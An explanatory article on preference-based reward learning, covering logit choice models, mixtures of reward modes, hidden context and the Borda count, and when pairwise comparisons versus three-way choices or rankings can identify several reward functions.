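# Learning several reward functions from one person: hierarchical comparison queries and the limits of a single reward

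## How does a machine learn what a person wants from comparisons?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for learning how a person wants a machine to behave. The person watches two short examples of behaviour, such as two ways a car might change lanes, and picks the better one. A program uses a series of these answers to estimate a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviours, and the machine then does whatever scores highest. Engineers have good reason not to write the reward function themselves. Hand-written ones often miss something that matters in a new situation, as *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) notes, and the user, rather than the designer, should ultimately decide what a robot pursues.

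In robotics, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) developed a version of the method that much later work builds on. Their program generated pairs of driving behaviours, asked a person to choose between them, and selected each new pair based on what the answer would reveal. In driving simulations, it approached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not select their questions. The researchers then tested it with real people.

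### Why comparisons and not demonstrations

The older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm, and a program searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be close to the best available. This works only if the person can perform the behaviour well. Sadigh and colleagues note that people struggle to move a robot arm with many joints or carry out an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also find it hard to put a number on how good a behaviour is, but most can still say which of two behaviours they prefer.

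Demonstrations can mislead even when the person is able to give them. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a simulated 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through six of those tasks in cars with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars so that the students would not recognise their own driving. The students tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was theirs, although the style they thought was their own had little to do with how they had actually driven. A simulator study of 15 students cannot establish what drivers in general want, but it shows how a car that faithfully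 copies someone's driving could fail to drive the way that person prefers.

Each comparison carries little information. It has two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit, whereas a demonstration gives an action for every moment of the behaviour. A robot might need an enormous number of answers to learn a complicated reward function this way, so researchers keep the reward functions simple and choose their questions carefully.

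### Trajectories, features and rewards

A *trajectory* is one stretch of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving, that the person sees as a single option. Formally, it is a sequence of states and actions. In driving, the states are the cars' positions and speeds, and the actions are what each car does at each time step.

A program cannot easily score raw sequences of that kind, so designers first reduce each trajectory to a few numbers called *features*, written φ. The driving simulator in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* used seven features, which measured closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, how well the car's heading matched the road's, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane, and driving in reverse. The designers fix this list in advance, so the person's answers determine only how much each feature counts and cannot add new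 ones.

The usual reward function is a weighted sum. Multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results, and the total is the reward:

R(A) = w · φ(A)

Here A is a trajectory, φ(A) is its list of features and w is the list of weights. In a made-up example with two features, speed and clearance from other cars, trajectory A has speed 3 and clearance 1, while trajectory B has speed 2 and clearance 2. A person who puts weight 1 on speed and weight 2 on clearance gives A a reward of 5 and B a reward of 6, and so prefers B. If the two weights are swapped, A gets 7 and B gets 6, so the preference reverses even though the trajectories and their features are the same.

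### The logit choice model

People do not always choose the option with the higher reward. They misjudge, they lose attention, or the two options are nearly as good as each other. The standard way to allow for this is the *logit choice model*, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options,

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

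Statisticians call this two-option case the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, the person picks each option half the time. The person picks the better option with probability 0.73 if the difference is 1, and 0.95 if it is 3. In the example above, the person who puts more weight on clearance picks B in about 73 of 100 cases.

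The size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. Doubling all of them doesn't change any ranking but makes the choices more decisive, so the weights express both what a person cares about and how reliably that person acts on it. Some researchers separate the two by multiplying the reward difference by a *rationality coefficient*. In a small pilot for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the coefficient averaged 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also had to name the feature that had decided their choice. At a reward difference of 1, those values correspond to picking the better option about 83% and over 99% of the time. According to the paper, the coefficient was higher in the second case because the program chose pairs that differed in very few features and were easier to judge. The amount of human error therefore depends partly on the question.

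### Learning from one answer

The program starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate set of weights before the person has answered any questions. After each answer, it uses Bayesian updating to shift probability towards the candidates under which that answer was more likely.

Suppose speed is the only feature and its weight has three possible values: −1 (the person dislikes speed), 0 (does not care) and +1 (likes it). Each starts with probability one third. The person sees two trajectories whose speeds differ by one unit and picks the faster one.

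| Candidate weight | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| +1 | 0.333 | 0.731 | 0.487 |

The third column comes from the logit formula. The last column is the second multiplied by the third, divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.5. One answer has raised the probability of "likes speed" from a third to nearly a half. "Dislikes speed" is still possible, since someone who dislikes speed picks the faster car about a quarter of the time. A second answer of the same kind would change the three probabilities to 0.08, 0.29 and 0.62, and after ten in a row the probability of the weight +1 would be about 98%.

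Real systems use several features and a continuous range of weights, so the program stores a large sample of candidate weights instead of a table. The step is otherwise the same. The program can multiply the probabilities of the answers together because it assumes that each answer depends only on the person's weights and the current question, not on earlier questions or answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that collects much of this research, states this assumption.

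Much reward modelling for language models uses the same choice model. An annotator, or sometimes another language model, picks the better of two responses to one prompt. A neural network, rather than a weighted sum, computes the reward, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model as part of the standard recipe, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the model as the binary logit that economists use for consumer choice. Such training usually produces one best-fitting network, whereas the Bayesian method keeps track of the remaining uncertainty. Bıyık notes that the Bayesian calculation becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows.

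### When one set of weights is not enough

The approach described so far assumes a *static reward function*, meaning one set of weights for all of a person's choices, whatever came before. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) doubt that this fits real drivers. They observe that someone stuck behind a slow car gets impatient and may temporarily care more about getting ahead and less about avoiding a collision.

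A *mode* is a state of the person in which one reward function governs choice. In the speed and clearance example, the two sets of weights could belong to one driver, who puts more weight on clearance when calm and more on speed when impatient. Within each mode, the driver's choices still follow the logit model. The program is given the driver's choice of trajectory but not the mode.

The simplest model with several modes is a *mixture*. Each answer comes from one of several reward functions, and each reward function has some fixed probability, its *share*, of being the one at work. If the driver is calm three quarters of the time, the probability of choosing B over A is

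0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27 ≈ 0.62

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) set up their problem this way in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* and try to recover both the weights and the shares. Preferences that need more than one mode to describe are called *multi-modal*. Here the term does not refer to systems that handle both text and images.

It can also cause a different confusion, because in statistics a mode is a peak, and a single reward function can have two peaks. Bıyık's dissertation separates the two ideas with a traffic scene from *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020), by Cao and colleagues. A red car is about to make an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic that no signal holds back. A truck hides an oncoming blue car until the red car is already at the intersection. An aggressive driver accelerates and clears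 the crossing before the blue car arrives. A timid driver creeps forward and brakes hard on seeing the blue car. Both are safe, but a driver who does something in between may crash.

Suppose that speed is the only feature, with 1 for the timid turn, 3 for the aggressive turn and 2 for the one that ends in an accident. No weighted sum can rank both safe turns above the accident, because a reward that rises or falls steadily with speed always places the accident between them. A *non-linear* reward can, as can a weighted sum with an added feature for collisions. For example, (speed − 2)² gives 1 for timid, 1 for aggressive and 0 for the accident, and adding a tenth of the speed changes these scores to 1.1, 1.3 and 0.2. This function scores both safe turns well above the accident, but it still gives a single ranking, with aggressive first, then timid, then the accident. A person who slightly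 prefers caution would rank timid first, then aggressive, then the accident.

A single consistent ranking cannot produce both orders. Bıyık argues that if a set of answers reflects both, the model needs more than one reward function, and a more flexible curve will not help.

That argument holds only if the person's answers are consistent. Under the logit model, a person with the scores just given would pick the timid turn over the aggressive one about 45% of the time by chance. Both orders can therefore appear in the answers of someone with one reward function and no strong preference between the safe turns.

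When there really are several reward functions, they may belong to different people. Myers and colleagues describe a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is so full that other fruit may fall off, the shelf for cooked meals has some room, and the shelf with plenty of room normally holds toys. People will disagree about the best place, though each person may be consistent. Pooling their answers without names produces contradictory data. Recording who gave each answer and fitting a reward function to each person at least partly solves this, though it leaves fewer answers for each function.

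That remedy fails if the reward functions belong to one person, such as the usually timid driver in a hurry described by Myers and colleagues, because every answer has the same name on it. Sorting the answers by hand is also hard, since nobody can say exactly where timid driving stops and aggressive driving starts. The mixture formula is the same in both situations, but a calm driver can become impatient partway through the questions, whereas one banana-owner does not turn into another. The reason for the driver's change is often visible on the road. Fixed shares give how often the driver is impatient, but not why. Basu and colleagues try to learn the cause too, by linking comparisons into a sequence in which each continues from the trajectory the person has just chosen.

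## What goes wrong when one reward function is fitted to a person with several?

Consider a driver with two modes that differ only in how she feels about speed. In 70% of her choices her weight on speed is +4, and in the other 30% it is −4. A program shows her pairs of trajectories that are one unit of speed apart and otherwise identical. She picks the faster one with probability 0.982 in the first mode and 0.018 in the second, so over many questions the faster one wins with probability

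0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.693

A program that assumes a static reward function fits the single weight that would produce this probability, which under the logit model is ln(0.693 / 0.307) ≈ 0.81. That weight describes somebody with a mild taste for speed, but at any moment this driver is either very keen on speed or strongly against it.

The fitted model also overestimates how often she makes mistakes. In both modes she goes against her current preference less than 2% of the time, but the model treats every choice of the slower trajectory as a mistake and so puts her error rate at 31%. Basu and colleagues describe how this could happen with a driver. Another car merges aggressively in front of her, and she slows down to let it in. This annoys her, and when a later question shows a similar situation, she prefers to block the other car. If a program fits one reward function to both answers,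 her change of preference looks like noise.

If the two modes are equally common, the faster trajectory wins half the time and the fitted weight on speed is 0. That weight implies she doesn't care about speed, although she cares strongly in every choice. If a car used that reward function, any other feature, however minor, could determine how fast it drives.

A single reward function also mispredicts trade-offs between a feature on which the modes disagree and one on which they agree. Suppose the 70/30 driver gives clearance from other cars a weight of 2 in both modes, and the program has learned from pairs that differ in one feature at a time. It learns weights of 0.81 for speed and 2 for clearance. If she then chooses between two new trajectories, one of which is a unit faster but has a unit less clearance, the fitted weights give the faster one a 23% chance. She actually picks it 62% of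 the time, because in her more common mode speed matters twice as much as clearance.

Even the figure of 0.81 depends on which questions are asked. The table shows the same calculation for pairs with smaller and larger differences in speed.

| Difference in speed | Probability that she picks the faster one | Weight that fits this probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.652 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.81 |
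| 2 | 0.700 | 0.42 |

For a person with one reward function, the three numbers in the last column would be equal. Here they fall because the driver is already almost certain in each mode, so doubling the difference barely changes what she does. For very small differences, the fitted weight approaches 1.6, the average of her two weights.

### Preferences that go in a circle

With three options, a person's majority answers to each pair may not form a ranking. Suppose a person has three modes, each active a third of the time, and makes no errors in any of them. The first mode ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Option a beats b in the first and third modes, so it wins two thirds of their comparisons. Likewise, b beats c and c beats a two thirds of the time. The majority answers therefore form a cycle, even though each mode is consistent.

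A reward function gives each option one score, so it cannot represent a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a. If the program asks about the three pairs equally often, the best logit fit gives all three options the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Raising the score of a would improve the prediction for a against b but worsen the prediction for a against c. A more flexible reward function, such as a neural network, does no better because it still gives each option one score.

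If the program never asks the person to compare a and c, it can't detect the circle. The best fit then puts a above b and b above c, with a gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 each time, and predicts that a would beat c in 80% of comparisons, when the true figure is 33%.

When people make errors, two modes and one feature are enough to produce a circle of preferences. Suppose trajectories have speeds 0, 1 and 2, and a driver's weight on speed is +1 in 60% of her choices and −2 in the rest. She chooses slow over medium 51.4% of the time, medium over fast 51.4% of the time, and fast over slow 53.6% of the time. It would take thousands of answers to detect margins this small.

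### Hidden context and the Borda count

These examples are all cases of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the data the program learns from. The driver's mode is hidden context, as is the annotator's identity when a company pools answers from many people, and the day of the week if it affects what people choose. If the designers can record the cause, such as a slow car ahead, they may be able to remove the problem by making that cause an input to the reward function.

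The main example involves many people. A company builds a chatbot to help American high school students apply to college and trains it on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most customers but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

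Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases the scores fitted by the standard method rank the options by their *Borda count*, which is an option's average probability of beating each of the others. This result holds when the program has unlimited answers, draws its pairs uniformly from a fixed set of options, and can give each option any score. The Borda count takes its name from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

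The proof uses the fact that, at the best logit fit, each option's predicted number of wins across all opponents equals its actual number. If a won more often than b overall, a must have the higher score, because otherwise the model would predict no more wins for a than for b.

A high Borda count is not the same as a high average reward. The paper gives an example with three options:

| Option | Reward | Average reward | Borda count |
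|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a has by far the highest average and beats each of b and c in 60% of comparisons, but the fitted reward function ranks b first. This happens because b beats c 90% of the time, which lifts its win count above a's. Without c, a would rank first. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one head-to-head a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it among the known defects that preference learning inherits from the Borda count.

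The result therefore depends on which options the program compares and how often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small change in sampling changes the result. Two equally common types of user assign rewards to three responses. The first type assigns 6, 1 and 4, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, the fit ranks the second response highest. If it makes up 4%, the fit ranks the first response highest, even with unlimited data.

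This matters for programs that choose their own questions, as many in robotics do. If such a program asks about some options more than others, it may change which reward function it converges to, as well as how quickly it converges. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, and it samples new and highly ranked models more often than others.

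The Borda result doesn't carry over exactly to most robotics work, where the reward function is a weighted sum of a few features. Such a sum can't score each option independently, so the best fit matches the feature totals of the chosen options, not each option's number of wins. The result still depends on which questions are asked, as the speed examples above show.

### Detecting hidden context

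Along with the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a diagnostic method called *distributional preference learning*. The network outputs a range of possible scores for each option, for example as a mean and a variance. This range can widen if people's answers about the option conflict. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options' means. A low r² suggests that something outside the data affects the answers.

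They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for both combined when the network was not given the standard that applied. A second version of the method gave lower values in the same order.

The test was easier than a real case. In the original data the prompts revealed the standard, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the pairs by the opposite standard. They also had the unmixed datasets for comparison. Someone with only the combined data and an r² of 0.53 cannot tell how much of the conflict comes from changing preferences and how much from ordinary carelessness, which also widens the ranges.

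### When the error is harmless

Sometimes a single reward function is good enough. If every mode ranks the same option first, that option also has the highest Borda count, whatever the shares of the modes. In the earlier speed and clearance example, the calm and impatient modes disagree about trajectories A and B. An empty lane might allow a third trajectory with speed 3, the same as A, and clearance 3, more than either. It scores 9 in both modes, well above A and B, so it suits the driver in either mode. Once traffic fills the lane, the car must choose between A and B, and the disagreement matters again.

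Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another harmless case, in which an option's reward in each context is its average plus a random deviation, drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. Under mild conditions, the fitted scores then rank the options by average reward. This is a reasonable model of somebody who judges every option a little inaccurately, but not of a driver who becomes impatient, because that change of mood raises the reward of all fast trajectories together and lowers that of the slow ones.

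### When the error is costly

The error is worse when a less common mode has much stronger preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example that can be adapted to the driver. In 70% of her choices she mildly likes speed, with a weight of +1, and in the other 30% she strongly dislikes it, with a weight of −10. Her average weight is −2.3, but on a pair one unit apart in speed she still picks the faster trajectory 51.2% of the time, so the fitted weight is slightly positive. Changing −10 to −1,000 would make almost no difference, because she already picks the slower trajectory nearly every time in that mode, and her answers don't record how strongly she prefers it.

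If that mode is fear on an icy road, a car that follows the fitted weight speeds up when slowing down matters most. But ignoring extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Researchers in this area usually use average reward as their measure, but whether a machine should maximise it for one person with conflicting moods is a separate question.

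A single fitted reward can also favor a compromise over options with a higher average reward. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The fit ranks medium summaries first even though only the third type prefers them, and long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward.

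Gölz and colleagues describe a failure that appears only when the machine cannot choose the option it learned most about. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular option c, and few compare a with b. No set of scores matches all three win rates, so the best fit is accurate for the pairs with c and inaccurate for a against b. This does no harm while c is available, but without c the machine has to choose between a and b using the least accurate part of the fit.

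### Measured costs

Several studies have measured the resulting errors, nearly all of them for groups of people whose preferences differ. Shirali and colleagues used the largest set of real opinions, responses to 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated the Borda ranking that comparisons would produce. For 306 questions, or 20%, the ranking changed with the mix of options in the comparisons, and for 136 the top option changed. In half of the affected questions, shifting 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to cause the change. The respondents chose from a list and never compared pairs, so these figures rely on a logit-type model of their choices.

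In a second experiment, the same researchers relabelled pairs of chatbot responses as if the judges were three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length responses. A reward model that ignored the types agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases. A model trained only on pairs that all three types labelled the same way agreed with it in 93.9%. This gain of 4.3 percentage points is modest, and it required a label from every type for every pair.

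Aouad and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap. They used a language model to imitate 200 people who had answered long surveys, and had it judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The standard fit disagreed with the average preference on 12 to 13% of the pairs. Their own method, which counts only which option most answers favour and not by how much, reduced this to about 8%. Splitting the simulated people into two groups, each with its own reward function, also helped, but three or five groups gave worse results than two. A language model produced all of these preferences, including the "true" average, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about people.

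To test safety, Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response. A reward model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the relabelled mixture. The model trained on the mixture was also slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness than one trained on helpfulness alone (68.2% against 72.6%).

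None of these experiments followed one person whose preferences changed. The same arithmetic applies to one person if their modes occur in fixed proportions, but the size of the loss depends on how far apart the modes are. Disagreements between people about politics or the length of a summary are a poor guide to how far apart one person's modes are. Estimating the loss directly requires fitting a model with one mode, and then a model with two, to the same person's answers.

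### Why more answers do not help

Collecting more answers narrows the uncertainty around a wrong estimate without correcting it. After 1,000 answers about pairs one unit apart, the program would put the 70/30 driver's weight at about 0.81, with a standard error of 0.07. After 10,000, the standard error would be 0.02, and the program would have ruled out both of her real weights, +4 and −4.

Even a better algorithm cannot always recover the average, because different sets of preferences can produce identical answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options and two equally common contexts. The first option is always worth 0. In one scenario the second option is worth 3 or −1 depending on the context, for an average of 1. In the other it is worth 1 or −3, for an average of −1. If people always pick the better option, they pick each one half the time in both scenarios, so any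 algorithm must be wrong in one scenario about which option has the higher average.

That example depends on people never making mistakes. Under the logit model, people err more often when the difference in reward is small, and the second option would win 61% of the time in the first scenario and 39% in the second, so errors give some information about how strongly people feel. But Shirali and colleagues prove that for any choice model in which the probabilities change continuously with the rewards, including the logit model, anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the highest average reward.

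Gölz and colleagues work out how much reward can be lost, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and multiplying the differences by a rationality coefficient. With a coefficient of 4 and many options, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee more than about 48% of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited users. They prove a guarantee of about 23% for the standard fit. These are worst cases, in which a small group values one option highly, everybody else slightly prefers the alternatives, and the two effects cancel so that every comparison splits evenly.

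Collecting at least two answers from each user can get around this problem. The proof by Gölz and colleagues then no longer covers every possible method, because correlations between a user's answers may reveal the groups. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people disagree, which lets them correct part of the error. For a single person with several modes, both answers would have to come from the same mode, and knowing who gave them does not guarantee that.

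## Can pairwise comparisons reveal the separate reward functions, or are rankings needed?

A model is *identifiable* if unlimited answers of a given kind would determine its parameters. This requires any two different settings of the parameters to give different probabilities to at least one possible answer. The parameters of a mixture are the rewards in each mode and each mode's share. Renaming the modes or adding a constant to all the rewards in one mode doesn't count as a different setting, because neither change affects any choice. If a mixture is not identifiable, a program can fit a person's answers perfectly and still infer modes the person doesn't have.

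### Three people with the same pairwise answers

Suppose a person chooses among three items, a, b and c, and has two equally common modes. The items' rewards are 3, 0 and −3 in one mode and −3, 0 and 3 in the other. She picks a over b with probability 0.953 in the first mode and 0.047 in the second, so overall she picks a exactly half the time. The same is true of the other two pairs, because the second mode reverses every difference in reward.

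A second person has the same pattern with a and b exchanged, so a is in the middle. A third person has one mode and doesn't care which item he gets. All three people pick each item half the time in every pair, so no number of pairwise answers can distinguish them.

A program that asks for the favourite among all three items can separate them. The logit model gives these probabilities:

| Person | Picks a | Picks b | Picks c |
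|---|---|---|---|
| Two modes, b in the middle | 0.476 | 0.047 | 0.476 |
| Two modes, a in the middle | 0.047 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Indifferent | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

An item that is second best in both modes wins half of its pairwise comparisons but is hardly ever the favourite, which can be seen from three-way choices but not from pairwise comparisons.

### What rankings can identify

A three-way choice is enough for this example, but three items are too few in general, even if the person ranks all of them. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies mixtures in which every answer is a complete ranking. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends the logit model to rankings. The person picks a favourite from all the items, then from those that remain, and so on, with logit probabilities at each step.

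They proved three theorems, in which m is the number of items and k the number of modes:

- If k ≥ (m + 1)/2, the mixture is not identifiable.
- If k = 2 and m ≥ 4, the mixture is identifiable.
- If m ≥ 6 and k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, the mixture is generically identifiable. The half-brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so six items are enough for two modes, eight for six modes and ten for 24.

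The third theorem is weaker than the second because of the word "generically." *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that strict identifiability requires a unique answer for every setting of the parameters, while generic identifiability allows exceptions that together have zero volume. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being an exception.

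The proof of the first theorem shows how to construct different mixtures that produce the same distribution of rankings. Putting numbers into this construction gives an example with three items, where b and c are always equally good. One person ranks a first with probability 0.4 in 70% of her rankings and 0.8 in the other 30%. Another ranks a first with probability 0.2 in 20% of his rankings and 0.6 in the other 80%. For both people, a comes first 52% of the time, second 29.3% and last 18.7%, and each of the six possible rankings has the same probability for both. A fourth item removes the problem. In part of their proof for four items, Zhao and colleagues show that two matching mixtures would require a cubic equation to have four different roots, which is impossible.

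Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. The first theorem applies to four blocs and five candidates, and the third requires more candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the same votes equally well.

A complete ranking isn't always necessary. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two modes over four or more items are strictly identifiable from any one of these kinds of data:

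- the top three items in order, out of the whole set
- the top two items in order, together with comparisons of all pairs
- the favourite from every set of two, three and four items
- complete rankings of every set of four items

### What pairs can identify

Pairwise comparisons alone can't determine the rewards of two modes over three or four items, because there are more unknowns than probabilities. Two modes over n items have 2(n − 1) free rewards and one unknown share, while the data give one probability per pair. Three items give 3 probabilities for 5 unknowns, and four items give 6 for 7. Five items give 10 probabilities for 9 unknowns, so a unique solution becomes possible.

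Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that a mixture of two modes over at least five items is generically identifiable from pairs, even when the shares are unknown. Their proof rewrites the problem as a system of polynomial equations and uses algebraic geometry to show that almost all such systems have the same number of solutions, so counting the solutions in one suitable case is enough. They chose five items, with one set of scores in each mode and a share of 0.3, and used an algebra program to find exactly two solutions, which were the same mixture with the modes' names swapped. Each further item adds only linear equations, so the result extends to larger sets.

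Earlier results had needed more than pairwise comparisons. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (2018), by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, analysed two equally common modes using both pairs and three-way choices. A multinomial logit is the logit choice model with any number of options. Wenpin Tang's *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) extended this analysis to other shares and showed that identifiability can fail only on a negligible set of parameters. Tang left open the cases of unknown shares and of mixtures of more than two logits.

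Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers only two modes, and it assumes exact probabilities for every pair. Mirror-image modes with equal shares still can't be identified, however many items there are, because every pair splits evenly. They are among the exceptions with zero volume, but with a limited number of answers, modes close to an exception are almost as hard to identify. If the first person's modes had shares of 55% and 45%, she would pick a over b 54.5% of the time, and the gap from 50% would reach two standard errors only after about 490 answers to that question. Three-way choices could rule out indifference far sooner. In 20 answers she would usually pick b once or not at all, which an indifferent person would do in about 3 of every 1,000 such runs.

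### When the rewards depend on features

The theorems so far assume that each item's reward in each mode can be set independently of the others. In robotics, the same few feature weights determine the rewards of thousands of trajectories. This restriction removes most of the ambiguity, provided the features vary freely.

Let d be the first trajectory's features minus the second's. Under a reward function with weights w, the person picks the first trajectory with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d)). Under one with weights −w, they pick it with one minus that probability. Equal shares of w and −w therefore contribute an even split to every pair, whatever w is, so pairwise answers can reveal only how much more common w is than −w.

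Pairwise comparisons do reveal the surplus of w's share over −w's for every w, because logistic curves of different steepness are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If no mode is the exact opposite of another and the person is not indifferent in any mode, each mode's surplus equals its share. The surpluses then add up to 1, which leaves no share for any other mode. Unlimited pairwise answers would then determine all the weights and shares, for any finite number of modes.

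The driver from the previous section, with a weight of +4 on speed in 70% of her choices and −4 in the rest, fails this condition when speed is the only feature. The share of +4 exceeds the share of −4 by 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 could be split evenly between any two opposite weights or reflect indifference. A driver who likes speed in 40% of her choices and ignores it in the other 60% would answer every pair with the same probabilities, and so would someone who always likes speed but clicks at random 60% of the time. A car that speeds up would either suit the last two people or make no difference to them, but it would go against the first driver's strong preference in 30% of cases.

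A three-way choice distinguishes the first two drivers. If the program offers speeds of 0, 1 and 2, the driver with opposite modes picks the middle speed 2% of the time, and the driver who is sometimes indifferent picks it 21% of the time.

With a second feature, pairwise comparisons can also distinguish the two drivers. Suppose both put a weight of 2 on clearance in every mode. The first driver's weights on speed and clearance are then (4, 2) and (−4, 2), which are not opposites. Pairs that differ only in speed, or only in clearance, still can't distinguish the drivers. But if one trajectory is one unit faster and has one unit less clearance than the other, the first driver picks it 62% of the time and the second 42%.

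A real driver's modes are unlikely to be exact opposites, since even an impatient driver wants to avoid a crash. In practice, the questions must make people trade one feature against another, and such pairs are harder to judge. The argument also relies on the exact shape of the logistic curve. If a person's errors follow some other curve, a program may fit the mismatch by adding a mode the person doesn't have.

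### The case for three-way choices

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a more negative conclusion about pairs. Assuming linear rewards and many users who each answer one question, they prove that answers to pairwise comparisons do not determine the distribution of weights across the users. In their counterexample, half the users have weights w and the other half have −w, so the users split evenly on every pair.

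For three or more options they rely on a theorem from economics by Fox and colleagues (2012). It guarantees that the distribution of weights is identifiable under four conditions:

- Each question offers at least three options.
- The options' features vary over an open region around zero.
- The weights are independent of the features shown.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments not to grow too fast, which is true of the normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

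The users don't have to rank the options. One favourite from each user is enough.

This theorem is much more general than the results for two modes, since it covers any number of modes, as well as weights that vary continuously from user to user. The paper's subtitle, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", is accurate for that general problem, but pairs are enough in principle for a few modes if no two are opposites. The theorem also requires weights to be independent of features, which may not hold for the impatient driver. If a slow car in the scene makes her impatient, her weights depend on what the program shows her, and the theorem no longer applies.

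Chidambaram and colleagues also consider a user who answers many pairwise questions. If the questions vary enough, the answers determine that user's weights directly, because the log-odds of each answer are a linear function of the weights. The number of different questions has to grow with the number of weights, so complicated reward functions require many questions. This approach also assumes that the user stays in one mode throughout.

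### An algorithm for finding the types

To apply the idea to language models, Chidambaram and colleagues adapted *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward function. In this method, a response's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the model before training.

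The EM-DPO algorithm assumes a fixed number of user types and starts with one copy of the language model for each. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates the probability that each user belongs to each type by multiplying the type's current share of users by the probability that the type's model assigns to all of that user's answers. In the second, it sets each share to the average of these probabilities and retrains every model, giving most weight to the answers of users who probably belong to its type. Designers can tune the number of types. The result depends on the starting point, so the researchers begin from a rough clustering.

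An experiment tested the value of three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities. Each personality was a list of weights on five traits, and users chose which of several phrases suited them best. The first two personalities were exact opposites, each with a share of 30%. Each user answered only one question. The table shows how often the best-suited model for each personality predicted choices correctly.

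| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

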